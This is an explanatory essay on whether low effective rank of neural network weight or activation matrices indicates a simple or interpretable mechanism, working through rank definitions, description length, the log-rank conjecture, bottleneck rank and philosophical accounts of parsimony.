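# Does low effective rank show that a neural mechanism is simple or interpretable?

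## What effective rank measures and why it is taken as a sign of simplicity

Effective rank measures how many independent directions a matrix substantially uses. The measure comes from signal processing. Neural network researchers apply it to the matrices inside a network, and some take a low value as a sign that the network has found a simple solution, perhaps one that a person could understand. But effective rank describes a matrix's geometry, so several further assumptions must hold before a low value shows that a person could understand the solution.

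### Weights, activations and singular values

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An image or a piece of text enters as a list, and each layer multiplies the list it receives by a grid of adjustable numbers, called its weight matrix. Most layers then apply a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the final list is close to the desired one. The intermediate lists that an input produces are its activations. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, so activations can lie along a direction, and a matrix can stretch some directions more than others.

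In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, *d* is 4,096, so a square weight matrix of that width holds about 16.8 million numbers, too many for anyone to read one by one. The singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. For each piece, the matrix takes the part of the input that lies along the input direction, multiplies it by the strength and adds the result along the output direction. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The strengths are called singular values and are listed from largest to smallest. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. A matrix of rank one, however large, passes on only a single quantity about its input.

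Exact rank is of little use on real data because noise lifts nearly every singular value slightly above zero. In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli proposed a smooth substitute, partly because standard numerical optimization cannot minimize a quantity that takes only whole values. They divide each singular value $\sigma_i$ by the sum of all the singular values to get shares $p_i$ that add up to one. They then compute the entropy of the shares, $H = -\sum p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when a single direction has a share of one and largest when all directions have equal shares. The effective rank is $e^H$.

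Effective rank always lies between 1 and the rank, and it equals the rank exactly when all the nonzero singular values are equal. An effective rank of 3 therefore means that the strengths are as spread out as those of a matrix with three equally strong directions and no others. In a tutorial with examples from personality psychology, Del Giudice (2020) interprets the "effective dimensionality" of a set of variables the same way, as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

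Roy and Vetterli also proved that rescaling or rotating a matrix leaves its effective rank unchanged. The number depends only on the relative sizes of the matrix's singular values. This limits its use for understanding what a network is doing, because it doesn't reflect which directions the matrix reads from or what the rest of the network does with its output. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that different spatial arrangements of word vectors have the same effective rank if they share a set of singular values.

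### A worked example and the rival definitions

If a matrix has singular values 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, they sum to 12, so the strong direction has a share of 2/3 and each weak direction has a share of 1/12. The entropy of these shares is log 3, which gives an effective rank of 3. Other common measures give quite different values for the same matrix.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of nonzero singular values | 5 |
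| Effective rank, from the values | $e^H$ with shares $\sigma_i / \sum \sigma_j$ | 3.00 |
| Effective rank, from the squares | $e^H$ with shares $\sigma_i^2 / \sum \sigma_j^2$ | 1.36 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum \sigma_i^2)^2 / \sum \sigma_i^4$ | 1.13 |
| Stable rank | $\sum \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | 1.06 |

Squaring the singular values raises the strong direction's share from 67 to 94 percent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, credit Roy and Vetterli for their measure but normalize the squared singular values. Roy and Vetterli allow for this, remarking that most of their results hold under other norms with minor modifications.

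Applying the original formula to a covariance matrix also implicitly squares the data's singular values, because the singular values of a covariance matrix are proportional to the squares of those of the centred data. The same is true of a Gram matrix, the table of similarities between every pair of inputs, which Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) use in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*. They also omit the exponential, so the effective rank they plot is the entropy, and a value of 2 on their scale corresponds to about 7.4 directions.

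Stable rank divides the total squared strength by that of the strongest direction. *Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026) reports it alongside effective rank because stable rank mostly reflects whether one direction dominates, while effective rank reflects how much strength lies in the weaker directions.

The example matrix is therefore five-dimensional, three-dimensional or nearly one-dimensional, depending on how much weak directions count. The singular values alone cannot determine how much they should count. The right answer is 5 if later layers amplify what the four weak directions carry, and 1 if those directions carry noise.

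### Which matrix the number describes

The rank of a weight matrix limits what a layer can pass on for any input, whereas the rank of activations depends on the dataset as well as the network. To compute the latter, a researcher runs the network on a dataset, stacks the resulting activations into a matrix and finds that matrix's rank. This is the embedding dimension of the activations, the number of linear directions needed to contain them. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) shows how much the dataset can matter, using a model trained first on text and then on time series. During the second stage of training, the effective rank of the model's activations fell only moderately on time-series inputs but dropped from about 165 to about 25 on text. The model's errors on text rose at the same time, so here the fall in rank went with forgetting.

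An effective rank that is low relative to the full dimension can still be large in human terms. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activation vectors at each of several places in a language model. The outputs of the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, had an effective rank of about 60 percent of the full dimension, compared with about 90 percent elsewhere. They call this surprisingly low-dimensional, and it is low by comparison, but 60 percent of 4,096 dimensions is still about 2,460 directions.

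The effective rank of a model's weights need not match that of its activations either. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models and compared the effective rank of the last activations with that of the unembedding matrix, which turns those activations into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The two showed little correlation, and the researchers advise against using one in place of the other.

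A fine-tuning update is the difference between a weight matrix before and after further training, and its rank describes only that change. With low-rank adapters (LoRA), a popular method, the researcher freezes the original matrix and trains only a low-rank matrix to add to it. The original matrix therefore keeps its rank, and the researcher sets an upper limit on the update's rank before training begins.

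Rank counts linear directions, but activations may lie on a curved surface. The number of coordinates needed to locate a point on that surface is their intrinsic dimension, which can be smaller than the number of linear directions they span, called the embedding dimension. A helix has embedding dimension 3 and intrinsic dimension 1. The gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, the curve $(t, t^2, \ldots, t^{100})$ spans 100 linear directions but still has intrinsic dimension 1.

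Superposition would produce the opposite mismatch, with few dimensions holding many features. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that the hypothesis is still under debate. In their own experiments, they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. With a dictionary of one million entries for attention outputs, their best method left fewer than 1 percent unused. They chose the dictionary's size, so one million is not a count of the network's features. But the result suggests that someone examining a 2,460-dimensional space might have far more than 2,460 things to look at.

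A mechanism is the set of parts and interactions in a network that produces a given behaviour. It usually spans several matrices with nonlinear functions between them, so a rank measured at one place describes only part of it.

### Why low rank looks like simplicity

Low rank is taken as a sign of simplicity partly because a low-rank matrix has fewer free parameters. An *m* by *n* matrix of rank *r* has only $r(m + n - r)$, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank 8 has 65,472 instead of 16.8 million. However, this formula applies to exact rank. A matrix with low effective rank but full exact rank has as many free parameters as any other full-rank matrix of its size until someone removes the directions with small singular values and checks that the network still works.

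A low-rank matrix also leaves less to inspect. Someone who wants to know what the rank-8 matrix does only has to examine eight pairs of directions. How much this helps depends on whether each direction means something by itself. The singular value decomposition makes the directions perpendicular, but that doesn't guarantee that each one is meaningful.

One argument for treating low rank as a sign of simplicity comes from training. Networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, gives the usual explanation that gradient-based training tends towards solutions of low complexity, though nobody has yet established which measure of complexity applies. Razin proposes notions of rank as the measure and studies matrix completion, where the task is to recover a matrix from some of its entries. Many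 matrices fit the visible entries. If one writes the unknown matrix as a product of several others and trains those from small starting values, the result tends to have low rank, although nothing in the set-up forbids a high one. Razin and collaborators proved that in some completion problems, with probability at least one half over the random start, every norm grows towards infinity while the rank falls essentially to its minimum. This contradicts an earlier conjecture that training minimizes the sum of the singular values, which is itself a norm. Razin and collaborators also showed a similar tendency towards low rank in certain nonlinear networks.

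Weight decay, a routine penalty on the squares of the weights, can also favor low rank. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) explains why using a simplified network, a chain of *L* matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. The smallest penalty that can produce a product with singular values $\sigma_i$ is proportional to $\sum \sigma_i^{2/L}$. For the values 8, 1, 1, 1, 1, this sum is 68 with one matrix, 12 with two and about 5.5 with ten. As the chain grows, the sum approaches 5, the rank of the product, so weight decay on a long chain depends mostly on how many singular values are nonzero and little on how large they are.

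Theory for more realistic networks also finds a tendency toward low rank. *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) derives it for networks of any width or depth trained with stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori) finds it at the points where training with weight decay converges. In the simplified model of *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026), the effective rank after long training falls steadily as layers are added and rises with the size of the starting weights.

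The evidence for equating low rank with simplicity is weaker than the theorems suggest, even if training favors simple solutions and the solutions it finds have low rank. Huh and colleagues found that deeper networks have lower effective ranks even with random weights, before training has produced any mechanism. Galanti and colleagues looked for a benefit from low rank on new data and found only a marginal one.

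The tendency also depends on how the model is trained. In Galanti and colleagues' analysis, stronger weight decay lowers the rank, but in the unembedding matrices of Kulkarni and colleagues' language models it kept the effective rank high. These results concern different matrices and set-ups, so they need not contradict each other, but they make it hard to state a general law. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also matters. Muon, a recent optimizer, evens out the singular values of each update. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that it gave weight matrices with much more even singular values than Adam, the standard choice, and a lower loss on held-out text (3.57 against 3.92 in one comparison). *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves, for a simple model, that the two optimizers reach the same loss but Muon's solution has a higher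 effective rank.

Rank can also rise or stay high during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that in two families of language models, the activations spread into more directions after a short warm-up and later contract. Gowda and Mittal followed 4,084 small networks and found that the largest group, 43 percent, kept a high rank throughout. Another 27 percent were stuck at a rank of about one, the lowest possible. This was mostly a sign of failure, since fewer than 1 percent of these networks learned their task to the strictest standard.

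### The four steps from low rank to understanding

Spelled out, the inference from a low effective rank to an understandable mechanism looks like this:

1. The measured effective rank is low, so the mechanism has few dimensions.
2. It has few dimensions, so it has a short description.
3. It has a short description, so it computes a simple function.
4. It computes a simple function, so a person can follow how it works.

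Each step can fail while the others hold. A low effective rank may result from the choice of formula or dataset, or describe only one part of the mechanism. Even a few dimensions may take many bits to specify, since a single direction in Llama's activation space is a list of 4,096 numbers. A short rule applied repeatedly can produce very intricate behaviour. And a person may know exactly which function a network computes, such as addition, without being able to follow how the network computes it.

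These gaps remain when rank is extended to nonlinear functions. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) shows that very deep networks with weight decay tend to learn functions that have low rank in this extended sense. One such measure, the bottleneck rank, is the smallest *k* for which a function can be computed by mapping the input to *k* numbers and then mapping those numbers to the output. The definition does not limit how complicated either mapping can be.

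Huh and colleagues give the best-known description of low effective rank as "simplicity". They write that they "do not make any claims on the simplicity of the function", only on the simplicity of the embeddings, by which they mean lower effective rank. This distinction is easier to miss in Huh's later thesis, *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*. Its abstract opens with the human search for simple principles behind the world's complexity, then presents the effective rank of learned representations as evidence of an "intrinsic simplicity bias" in networks.

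Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, go further and define simplicity bias in terms of the function a network computes. A network has the bias if its output depends only on a low-dimensional projection of the input, even though the discarded part would have been enough to classify the data well. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very wide network with one hidden layer comes to rely on a single input coordinate, the one where a single cut-off separates the two classes. This rule is simple. But in each of the other coordinates, one class lies on both sides of the other, so no single cut-off separates them, and a network that relied only on one of those coordinates would also satisfy the definition. Both rules depend on one dimension, so the simplicity of the learned rule comes from the shape of its boundary.

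## Mathematical evidence on rank and description length

The claim that few dimensions imply a short description is mathematical, so proofs and small calculations can test it without training a network. The claim is partly right, because low rank limits how long a description needs to be. But a high-rank matrix can have a much shorter description than a low-rank one, and a single number can hold any amount of information unless its precision is limited.

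### Measuring the length of a description

The minimum description length (MDL) principle treats the choice of a model as a problem of sending data in as few bits as possible. The sender's message has two parts. The first states a model, and the second states whatever the receiver still needs to recover the data exactly. MDL prefers the model with the smallest total:

$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data given model}).$$

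Suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses with 900 heads. Sending the tosses one by one takes 1,000 bits. The sender can instead state the number of heads, which takes 10 bits, and then which arrangement of 900 heads occurred, which takes 465 bits, for a total of 475. A model that specified every toss would leave nothing for the second part, but stating the model would take 1,000 bits.

For a neural network, the first part is the list of weights and the second is a list of corrections for the examples it gets wrong. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, study networks that make no mistakes on their training data, so the list of corrections is empty. They write the weights as a string of bits and shorten it by replacing a repeated stretch with one copy and the number of repeats. They show how to convert any program in a small language, with loops,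 if-statements and basic arithmetic, into a network. If the program has $L$ statements and $V$ variables, and no value exceeds $B$ while it runs, the network's description has at most on the order of $L^3V^2\ln B$ bits.

Their main theorem is that, with high probability, the network with the shortest description among those that fit $n$ random examples of a program's output also does well on new examples. The proof is a counting argument. There are only about $2^s$ networks with descriptions of up to $s$ bits, and a network that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. When $n$ is well above $s/\varepsilon$, probably no network with that error rate and a description of up to $s$ bits fits all the examples.

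One example is telling primes from other numbers up to $N$, where the error rate is at most on the order of $(\ln N)/n$. Always answering "not prime" is wrong only about $1/\ln N$ of the time, so the bound is useful only when $n$ is well above $(\ln N)^2$. For $N$ equal to one million, $(\ln N)^2$ is about 191, but this ignores constants that may be large. The bound doesn't depend on the rank of the weight matrices. The theorem assumes that someone has found the shortest network, and ordinary training may not find it.

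Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a fixed programming language. Changing the language shifts this length by at most a constant, although the constant can matter a great deal for small objects. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the length of any program that outputs the object is an upper bound. Most objects have no short program, because there are fewer than $2^k$ programs shorter than $k$ bits. For example, fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

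### Why low rank limits description length

An $m$ by $n$ matrix of rank $r$ has $r$ independent columns, and every other column is a weighted sum of these. To write the matrix down, one can list the independent columns, which takes $mr$ numbers, and then give $r$ weights for each of the other $n-r$ columns. The total is the count of free parameters given earlier:

$$mr + r(n-r) = r(m+n-r).$$

Identifying the independent columns takes at most another $n$ bits. At 16 bits per number, describing a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank 8 therefore takes about 1.05 million bits, compared with 268 million for listing every entry.

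Rounding the stored numbers could invalidate this count. If the listed columns are nearly parallel, some weights may be enormous and turn small errors in the columns into large errors in the rebuilt matrix. Listing the $r$ columns that span the largest volume avoids this, because every weight then lies between −1 and 1. If the matrix's entries also lie in that range and each stored number is off by at most $\delta$, each rebuilt entry is off by at most about $2r\delta$. For rank 8 the error is at most about $16\delta$, which four extra bits per stored number offset. Low rank therefore limits the description length at any fixed accuracy.

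The cap depends on exact rank, which can be much higher than effective rank. If the strongest direction of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 90.5 percent of the total strength and the other 4,095 directions share the rest equally, the matrix has an effective rank of 3 but an exact rank of 4,096. An exact description may therefore need all 16.8 million numbers. Keeping only the strongest direction reduces this to 8,191 numbers, provided that losing less than three millionths of the total squared strength is acceptable.

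### Three matrices in the wrong order

Rank sets only an upper limit on a matrix's description length, and many matrices have descriptions far shorter than that limit. Three 64 by 64 matrices with 16-bit entries show how much ordering matrices by rank can differ from ordering them by description length. Listing every entry of such a matrix takes 65,536 bits.

| Matrix | Effective rank | Approximate description length |
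|---|---|---|
| Identity | 64 | a few words |
| Random permutation | 64 | 296 bits |
| Random rank-one matrix | 1 | 2,032 bits |

The 64 × 64 identity matrix leaves its input unchanged, and "ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere" describes it completely. A permutation matrix of the same size reorders the 64 input numbers. All the singular values of both matrices equal 1, so both have the highest possible effective rank. There are $64!$ permutations, so specifying one takes $\log_2 64! \approx 296$ bits. A rank-one matrix of the same size has $64+64-1 = 127$ free numbers, which take 2,032 bits at 16 bits each, more than either full-rank matrix needs.

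So the matrix with effective rank 1 takes about seven times as many bits to describe as the permutation with effective rank 64. A better code wouldn't shorten either description much, because the counting argument applies to both. In any fixed language, almost every random permutation needs nearly 296 bits and almost every random rank-one matrix needs nearly 2,032, up to an additive constant that depends on the language.

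Short descriptions are extremely rare among full-rank matrices. Of all 64 by 64 matrices with 16-bit entries, fewer than one in $2^{63{,}504}$ has a description shorter than 2,032 bits, so rank would be a good guide to description length if matrices were drawn at random. But training doesn't draw matrices at random, and some network designs force the weights into patterns that are both repetitive and high in rank. Convolution, a standard operation in image networks, applies the same small filter at every position. Suppose 64 numbers sit in a ring and the filter replaces each number with four times its value plus the values of its two neighbours. The filter has three numbers, or 48 bits, yet the equivalent 64 by 64 matrix has an effective rank of about 60.

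A rank-one matrix is still easy to explain in outline. It takes one weighted sum of its input and outputs a fixed pattern scaled by that sum. The 2,032 bits specify the weights and the pattern. Someone who needs only the outline may well find the rank-one matrix easier to understand than the permutation because of the kind of operation the matrix performs, even though its full description is longer.

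### One number can hold a whole dataset

Counting dimensions fails altogether when each number can have unlimited precision. The classic example uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of yes-or-no rules is. It is the largest number of points, in the most favourable arrangement, that the family can label in every possible way. If the family can do this for arbitrarily many points, its VC dimension is infinite. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line have a VC dimension of 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of a triangle's corners, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen.

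A line that separates points in the plane into two classes has an equation with three coefficients. The VC dimension of such classifiers is also three, so their flexibility and number of parameters happen to match. But the rule that labels $x$ "yes" when $\sin(wx)$ is positive has infinite VC dimension with only one parameter, $w$.

A single number $w$ can encode any yes/no labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, with "yes" where $\sin(wx)$ is positive and "no" where it is negative. One such $w$ is $\pi$ times the sum of 1 and $10^i$ for every point $i$ labelled "no". For three points labelled no, yes, no, this gives $w = 1{,}011\pi$, and the values of $wx$ are $101.1\pi$, $10.11\pi$ and $1.011\pi$. Sine repeats every $2\pi$, so these are equivalent to $1.1\pi$, $0.11\pi$ and $1.011\pi$, where sine is negative, positive and negative, matching the labels. Each label has its own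 digit in $w$, so the method works for any number of points. A layer that multiplies $x$ by $w$ has a 1 by 1 weight matrix, so its effective rank is 1 whatever labels $w$ encodes.

Piantadosi (2018), in *One Parameter Is Always Enough*, extends the idea from labels to numerical data. For data points numbered $k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, with $\tau$ bits of accuracy for each, a single number $\theta$ can fit any scatter plot through the formula

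$$f_\theta(k) = \sin^2\left(2^{k\tau} \arcsin\sqrt{\theta}\right).$$

The digits of $\arcsin\sqrt{\theta}$, written in binary as a fraction of $\pi$, hold the data points one after another. Multiplying by $2^{k\tau}$ moves these digits $k\tau$ places to the left. The squared sine has period $\pi$, so the digits moved in front of the binary point have no effect, and the digits for point $k$ come first after it. *Real Numbers, Data Science and Chaos* (Boué, 2019) uses the same method to reproduce images and sound recordings from one parameter.

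None of these constructions saves any bits. In the sine rule, $w$ has about one digit per label, so it is as long as the list of labels. Storing 1,000 data points at 8 bits each takes a $\theta$ of about 8,000 bits. An MDL code would count all those digits in its first part. Limiting the parameter to $b$ bits also limits the family's flexibility, because the family then contains at most $2^b$ rules and its VC dimension is at most $b$.

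A 16-bit weight in a real network has far too few bits for such tricks, but a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional activation space can take up to 65,536 bits to specify, 16 for each coordinate.

### The log-rank conjecture

The best mathematical case for rank as a measure of simplicity comes from communication complexity, which studies how much information people must exchange to compute something together. One person holds $x$, another holds $y$, and they send each other bits until they both know the answer to a yes-or-no question $F(x,y)$. The communication complexity of $F$ is the number of bits that the best procedure needs in the worst case. The answers form a table with a row for every $x$, a column for every $y$, and entries of 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rank of this table gives both a lower and an upper bound on the communication complexity of $F$.

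*Parity Decision Trees* (Zhang, 2026) credits the lower limit to Mehlhorn and Schmidt. The limit holds because each bit tells the listener something about the sender's row or column, and so splits the block of possible cells in two. When the conversation ends after $c$ bits, there are at most $2^c$ possible blocks, and every cell in a block has the same answer. A block of ones is a rank-one matrix, so the whole table is a sum of at most $2^c$ rank-one matrices, and its rank is at most $2^c$. The number of bits needed is therefore at least $\log_2$ of the rank.

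A table of zeros and ones with rank $r$ has at most $2^r$ different rows, because the entries in $r$ independent columns determine the rest of each row. The first person can therefore name the type of row in $r$ bits and the second can reply with the one-bit answer, which gives an upper limit of $r+1$ bits.

These limits are exponentially far apart. In 1988 Lovász and Saks conjectured that the communication needed is close to the lower limit, never exceeding some fixed power of the logarithm of the rank. If they are correct, the rank alone determines how much communication a task needs, to within a power.

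The log-rank conjecture was still open in November 2026. Zhang wrote that month that the best general bounds were exponentially far from it, and *The Odd Shift is not sofic in dimensions $d \ge 3$* (2026) also lists it as open. AI systems settled many old problems in the field that autumn. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of one company's results as of October 7, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture but nothing on log-rank.

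Hambardzumyan, Lovett and Shirley (2026), in *The Log-Rank Conjecture*, give the best known general upper limit, proved by Sudakov and Tomon, as on the order of the square root of the rank in bits of communication. Pabbaraju (2026), in *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour*, constructs functions that require at least on the order of $(\log \text{rank})^2$ bits, so the power in the conjecture must be at least 2. Ignoring constants, for a table of rank $2^{20}$, or about a million, the square of the logarithm is 400 and the square root of the rank is 1,024, and the gap grows rapidly with the rank.

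Zhang proves the conjecture for functions that depend only on which bits of $x$ and $y$ differ and that a polynomial of sufficiently low degree can express. Earlier work required the degree to stay constant, but Zhang lets it grow slowly with the rank. For functions that depend only on which bits equal 1 in both inputs, *Quantum-Classical Equivalence for AND-Functions* (2026) reports that the conjecture holds up to a factor of $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of bits.

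Hambardzumyan and colleagues prove that any truth table of zeros and ones with rank $r$ can be built by adding and subtracting on the order of $r \log r$ blocks of ones. Each block amounts to the rule "if $x$ is in this set and $y$ is in that set, count 1," so the theorem gives low-rank tables a more readable form.

The proof starts from a largest possible set of columns in which different subsets always have different sums. If the set has $s$ columns, there are $2^s$ sums. Each sum is determined by its entries in $r$ rows, and each of these entries is a whole number from 0 to $s$, so $2^s \le (s+1)^r$. For rank $r = 8$, this allows at most 43 columns. Every remaining column must be a sum of some of these columns minus a sum of others, because otherwise it could be added to the set. Each of the 43 columns therefore contributes at most one block to add and one to subtract, so a table of any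 size needs at most 86 blocks. The open part of the log-rank conjecture is whether the subtractions can be removed without adding too many blocks.

This supports rank, but it depends on the entries being exactly 0 or 1 and on the rank being exact. Neither holds for the matrices inside a trained network. A natural relaxation allows the two people occasional random errors and replaces the rank with the smallest rank of any table that is close to the original in every cell. *Log-rank conjecture*, a problem list, records that the corresponding conjecture is false. Chattopadhyay, Mande and Sherif found a function of two $n$-bit inputs that requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits of communication, although its approximate rank is only on the order of $n^2$ and the logarithm of that rank is therefore only on the order of $\log n$.

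More importantly, the rank of a truth table is not the rank of a weight matrix. A truth table contains a function's answers to all possible inputs, while a weight matrix contains some of the numbers that a network uses to produce them. Suppose the task is to decide whether two whole numbers from 1 to 64 are equal. The truth table is the 64 by 64 identity, with rank 64. A small network can compute the difference $d = x - y$ and output

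$$\text{ReLU}(d+1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(d) + \text{ReLU}(d-1),$$

which is 1 when $d$ is zero and 0 for every other whole number. Both of the network's weight matrices have rank one.

The same example shows that communication complexity and description length are different measures. "Are they equal?" is about as short a description as a table can have, but computing the answer takes close to the most communication possible for a table of that size. Conversely, a single random block of ones inside a 64 by 64 table takes about 128 bits to specify but can be computed with two bits of communication.

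### Low-rank functions and irregularity

The bottleneck rank of a function is the fewest numbers through which it can pass its input, so it depends on what a network computes instead of on any one matrix. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) shows that even this measure needs a second term alongside it.

Jacot starts from the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of depth $L$ can compute a function $f$. This is the quantity that weight decay penalizes. For large depths it breaks down into

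$$R(f;L) = L\,R^{(0)}(f) + R^{(1)}(f) + \tfrac{1}{L}R^{(2)}(f) + \ldots$$

The first term multiplies the depth by a measure of rank, which Jacot conjectures to be the bottleneck rank. The second term measures how irregular the function is.

The exact cost is known for linear networks, so each term's contribution can be calculated. For the earlier example matrix, with singular values 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the cost at depth ten is 55.2. The rank contributes 50, twice the natural logarithm of the product of the singular values adds 4.2, and the third term supplies most of the remainder. A matrix with five singular values of 1 has the same rank and a cost of exactly 50, so the two costs differ only in the later terms.

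In nonlinear networks, $R^{(1)}$ depends on how strongly the function stretches small regions of its input. The Jacobian at a given point is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to a small change in the inputs. At any point where the Jacobian's rank equals $R^{(0)}$, $R^{(1)}$ is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values. A function can therefore have rank one and still be very irregular.

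A function with bottleneck rank 1 can fit any dataset. It maps each input to its own point on a line, then maps the line to a curve that passes through the required outputs. If the outputs are scattered at random through a space of $k$ dimensions, the curve has to wind throughout that space. Jacot finds that $R^{(1)}$ for such a function grows like $2(1-1/k)\log N$, where $N$ is the number of data points. With two dimensions and a million points, this is only about 14. Each extra bottleneck dimension adds an amount equal to the depth to the penalty, so in a deep enough network the winding curve has the lower penalty. Jacot had already proved that such solutions exist at large depths, but never saw training reach one, perhaps because they are irregular or occupy very narrow regions of weight space.

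Jacot's experiments also show that depth can change the measured rank while the task stays the same. Jacot trained networks of different depths on artificial data with a true rank of 2 and counted the singular values above 0.1 in the middle weight matrix. As depth increased, the count fell from 3 to 2 to 1. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and left all the weights at zero. Networks whose rank was below 2 did not fit the data. Jacot considers too high a rank less harmful than too low a rank, because a higher-rank function can approximate a lower-rank one as closely as desired, whereas forcing the rank too low requires a pathological function.

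The bottleneck rank also doesn't distinguish between functions that output a single number. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023) point out in *Linear Neural Network Layers Promote Learning Single- and Multiple-Index Models* that every such function has rank 1 whatever its structure, because the output itself can serve as the bottleneck. They instead count the independent input directions along which the function varies.

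Parkinson and colleagues study networks with one ReLU layer after a series of purely linear layers, and again rank is only part of the penalty. The other part is $R_2$, the penalty for computing the same function with a two-layer network. For a function that varies along one direction only, the penalty at depth $L$ is exactly $R_2^{2/L}$. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 changes its slope by 2 at every corner, so one corner gives an $R_2$ of about 2 and a thousand corners give about 2,000. At depth ten the penalties are about 1.1 and 4.6, so a thousand times as many corners only makes the penalty about four times as large. Parkinson and colleagues prove that the function that fits the training data with the smallest penalty cannot have too large an $R_2$, so a network that minimizes the penalty won't add corners without limit. But if the data themselves follow a thousand-corner zigzag, a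 network that fits them can still have rank one.

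## Philosophical arguments about simplicity and understanding

Philosophers of science have long debated what makes one theory simpler than another and, more recently, what it takes to understand something. Low rank is a narrow kind of simplicity, and even a mechanism that is simple in broader ways isn't guaranteed to be one a person can understand.

### Rank as a count of parts

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose criteria for choosing between explanations of a neural network and distinguish three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits. Conciseness is its length in bits, given the background theory the reader already holds. Complexity is the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Lower values are better on all three measures, but the measures can rank the same explanations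 differently.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it, so rank is a measure of parsimony. Effective rank is a similar count that gives weak components less weight. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, Baker distinguishes qualitative parsimony, which concerns the number of kinds of thing, from quantitative parsimony, which concerns the number of individual things. Rank measures quantitative parsimony, since the components are all of one kind. Most philosophers read Occam's razor, the advice not to multiply entities beyond necessity, as applying to kinds. David Lewis accepted it for kinds but recognized "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony".

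Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out a weakness in any such count: a highly complex object and a very simple one each count as one entity. The table shows how this affects rank for four 64 by 64 matrices with 16-bit entries. Its third column uses a fixed code that lists a matrix's free parameters.

| Matrix | Rank | Length in the fixed code | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 1 | 2,032 bits | very short |
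| Rank-one, filled in from the digits of π | 1 | 2,032 bits | short |
| Rank-one, filled in at random | 1 | 2,032 bits | about 2,032 bits |
| Identity | 64 | 65,536 bits | very short |

The first three matrices have the same rank. But the matrix of ones adds up its inputs and copies the total to every output, while specifying the random one takes 127 arbitrary numbers. The identity matrix has the highest possible rank but a very short description.

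Statisticians usually measure simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters, and Baker raises a similar problem for this measure. Mendel's experiments with peas gave an average ratio of 2.98 to 1 between dominant and recessive traits, and he took the true ratio to be 3 to 1. The hypotheses "3 to 1" and "2.98 to 1" each contain one number, so counting parameters doesn't show that the first is simpler. Counting directions likewise doesn't distinguish a direction whose entries are all ones from a direction whose entries are arbitrary decimals.

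A theory with fewer entities can also be harder to state. Astronomers posited Neptune before anyone had observed it, and adding the planet let them explain the irregular orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion. Interpretability researchers also add entities when they use sparse autoencoders. They replace the dimensions with a far larger dictionary, which they expect to be easier to understand because they hope a person can label its entries one at a time.

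The number of things a hypothesis posits can still matter. In the 1930s physicists noticed that some spin, a quantity that particles carry, went missing in a type of radioactive decay. They posited a single new particle, the neutrino, with a spin of ½. Ten particles with a spin of 1/20 each would have accounted for the missing spin equally well. But no experiment had found a missing spin of 1/20. If neutrinos have a spin of ½, the reason may be that no particle has so small a spin. That can't be the reason if neutrinos themselves have a spin of 1/20, so the ten-particle hypothesis needs an extra law, for instance that neutrinos always appear in groups of ten.

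Low rank can explain why some changes to a mechanism's input don't affect its output. If a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a rank of exactly 8, its input can change along 4,088 independent directions without changing its output. Knowing which changes have no effect is part of understanding the mechanism, and it doesn't require labeling any direction. Low effective rank supports only a weaker claim, because changes along the weak directions still have some effect.

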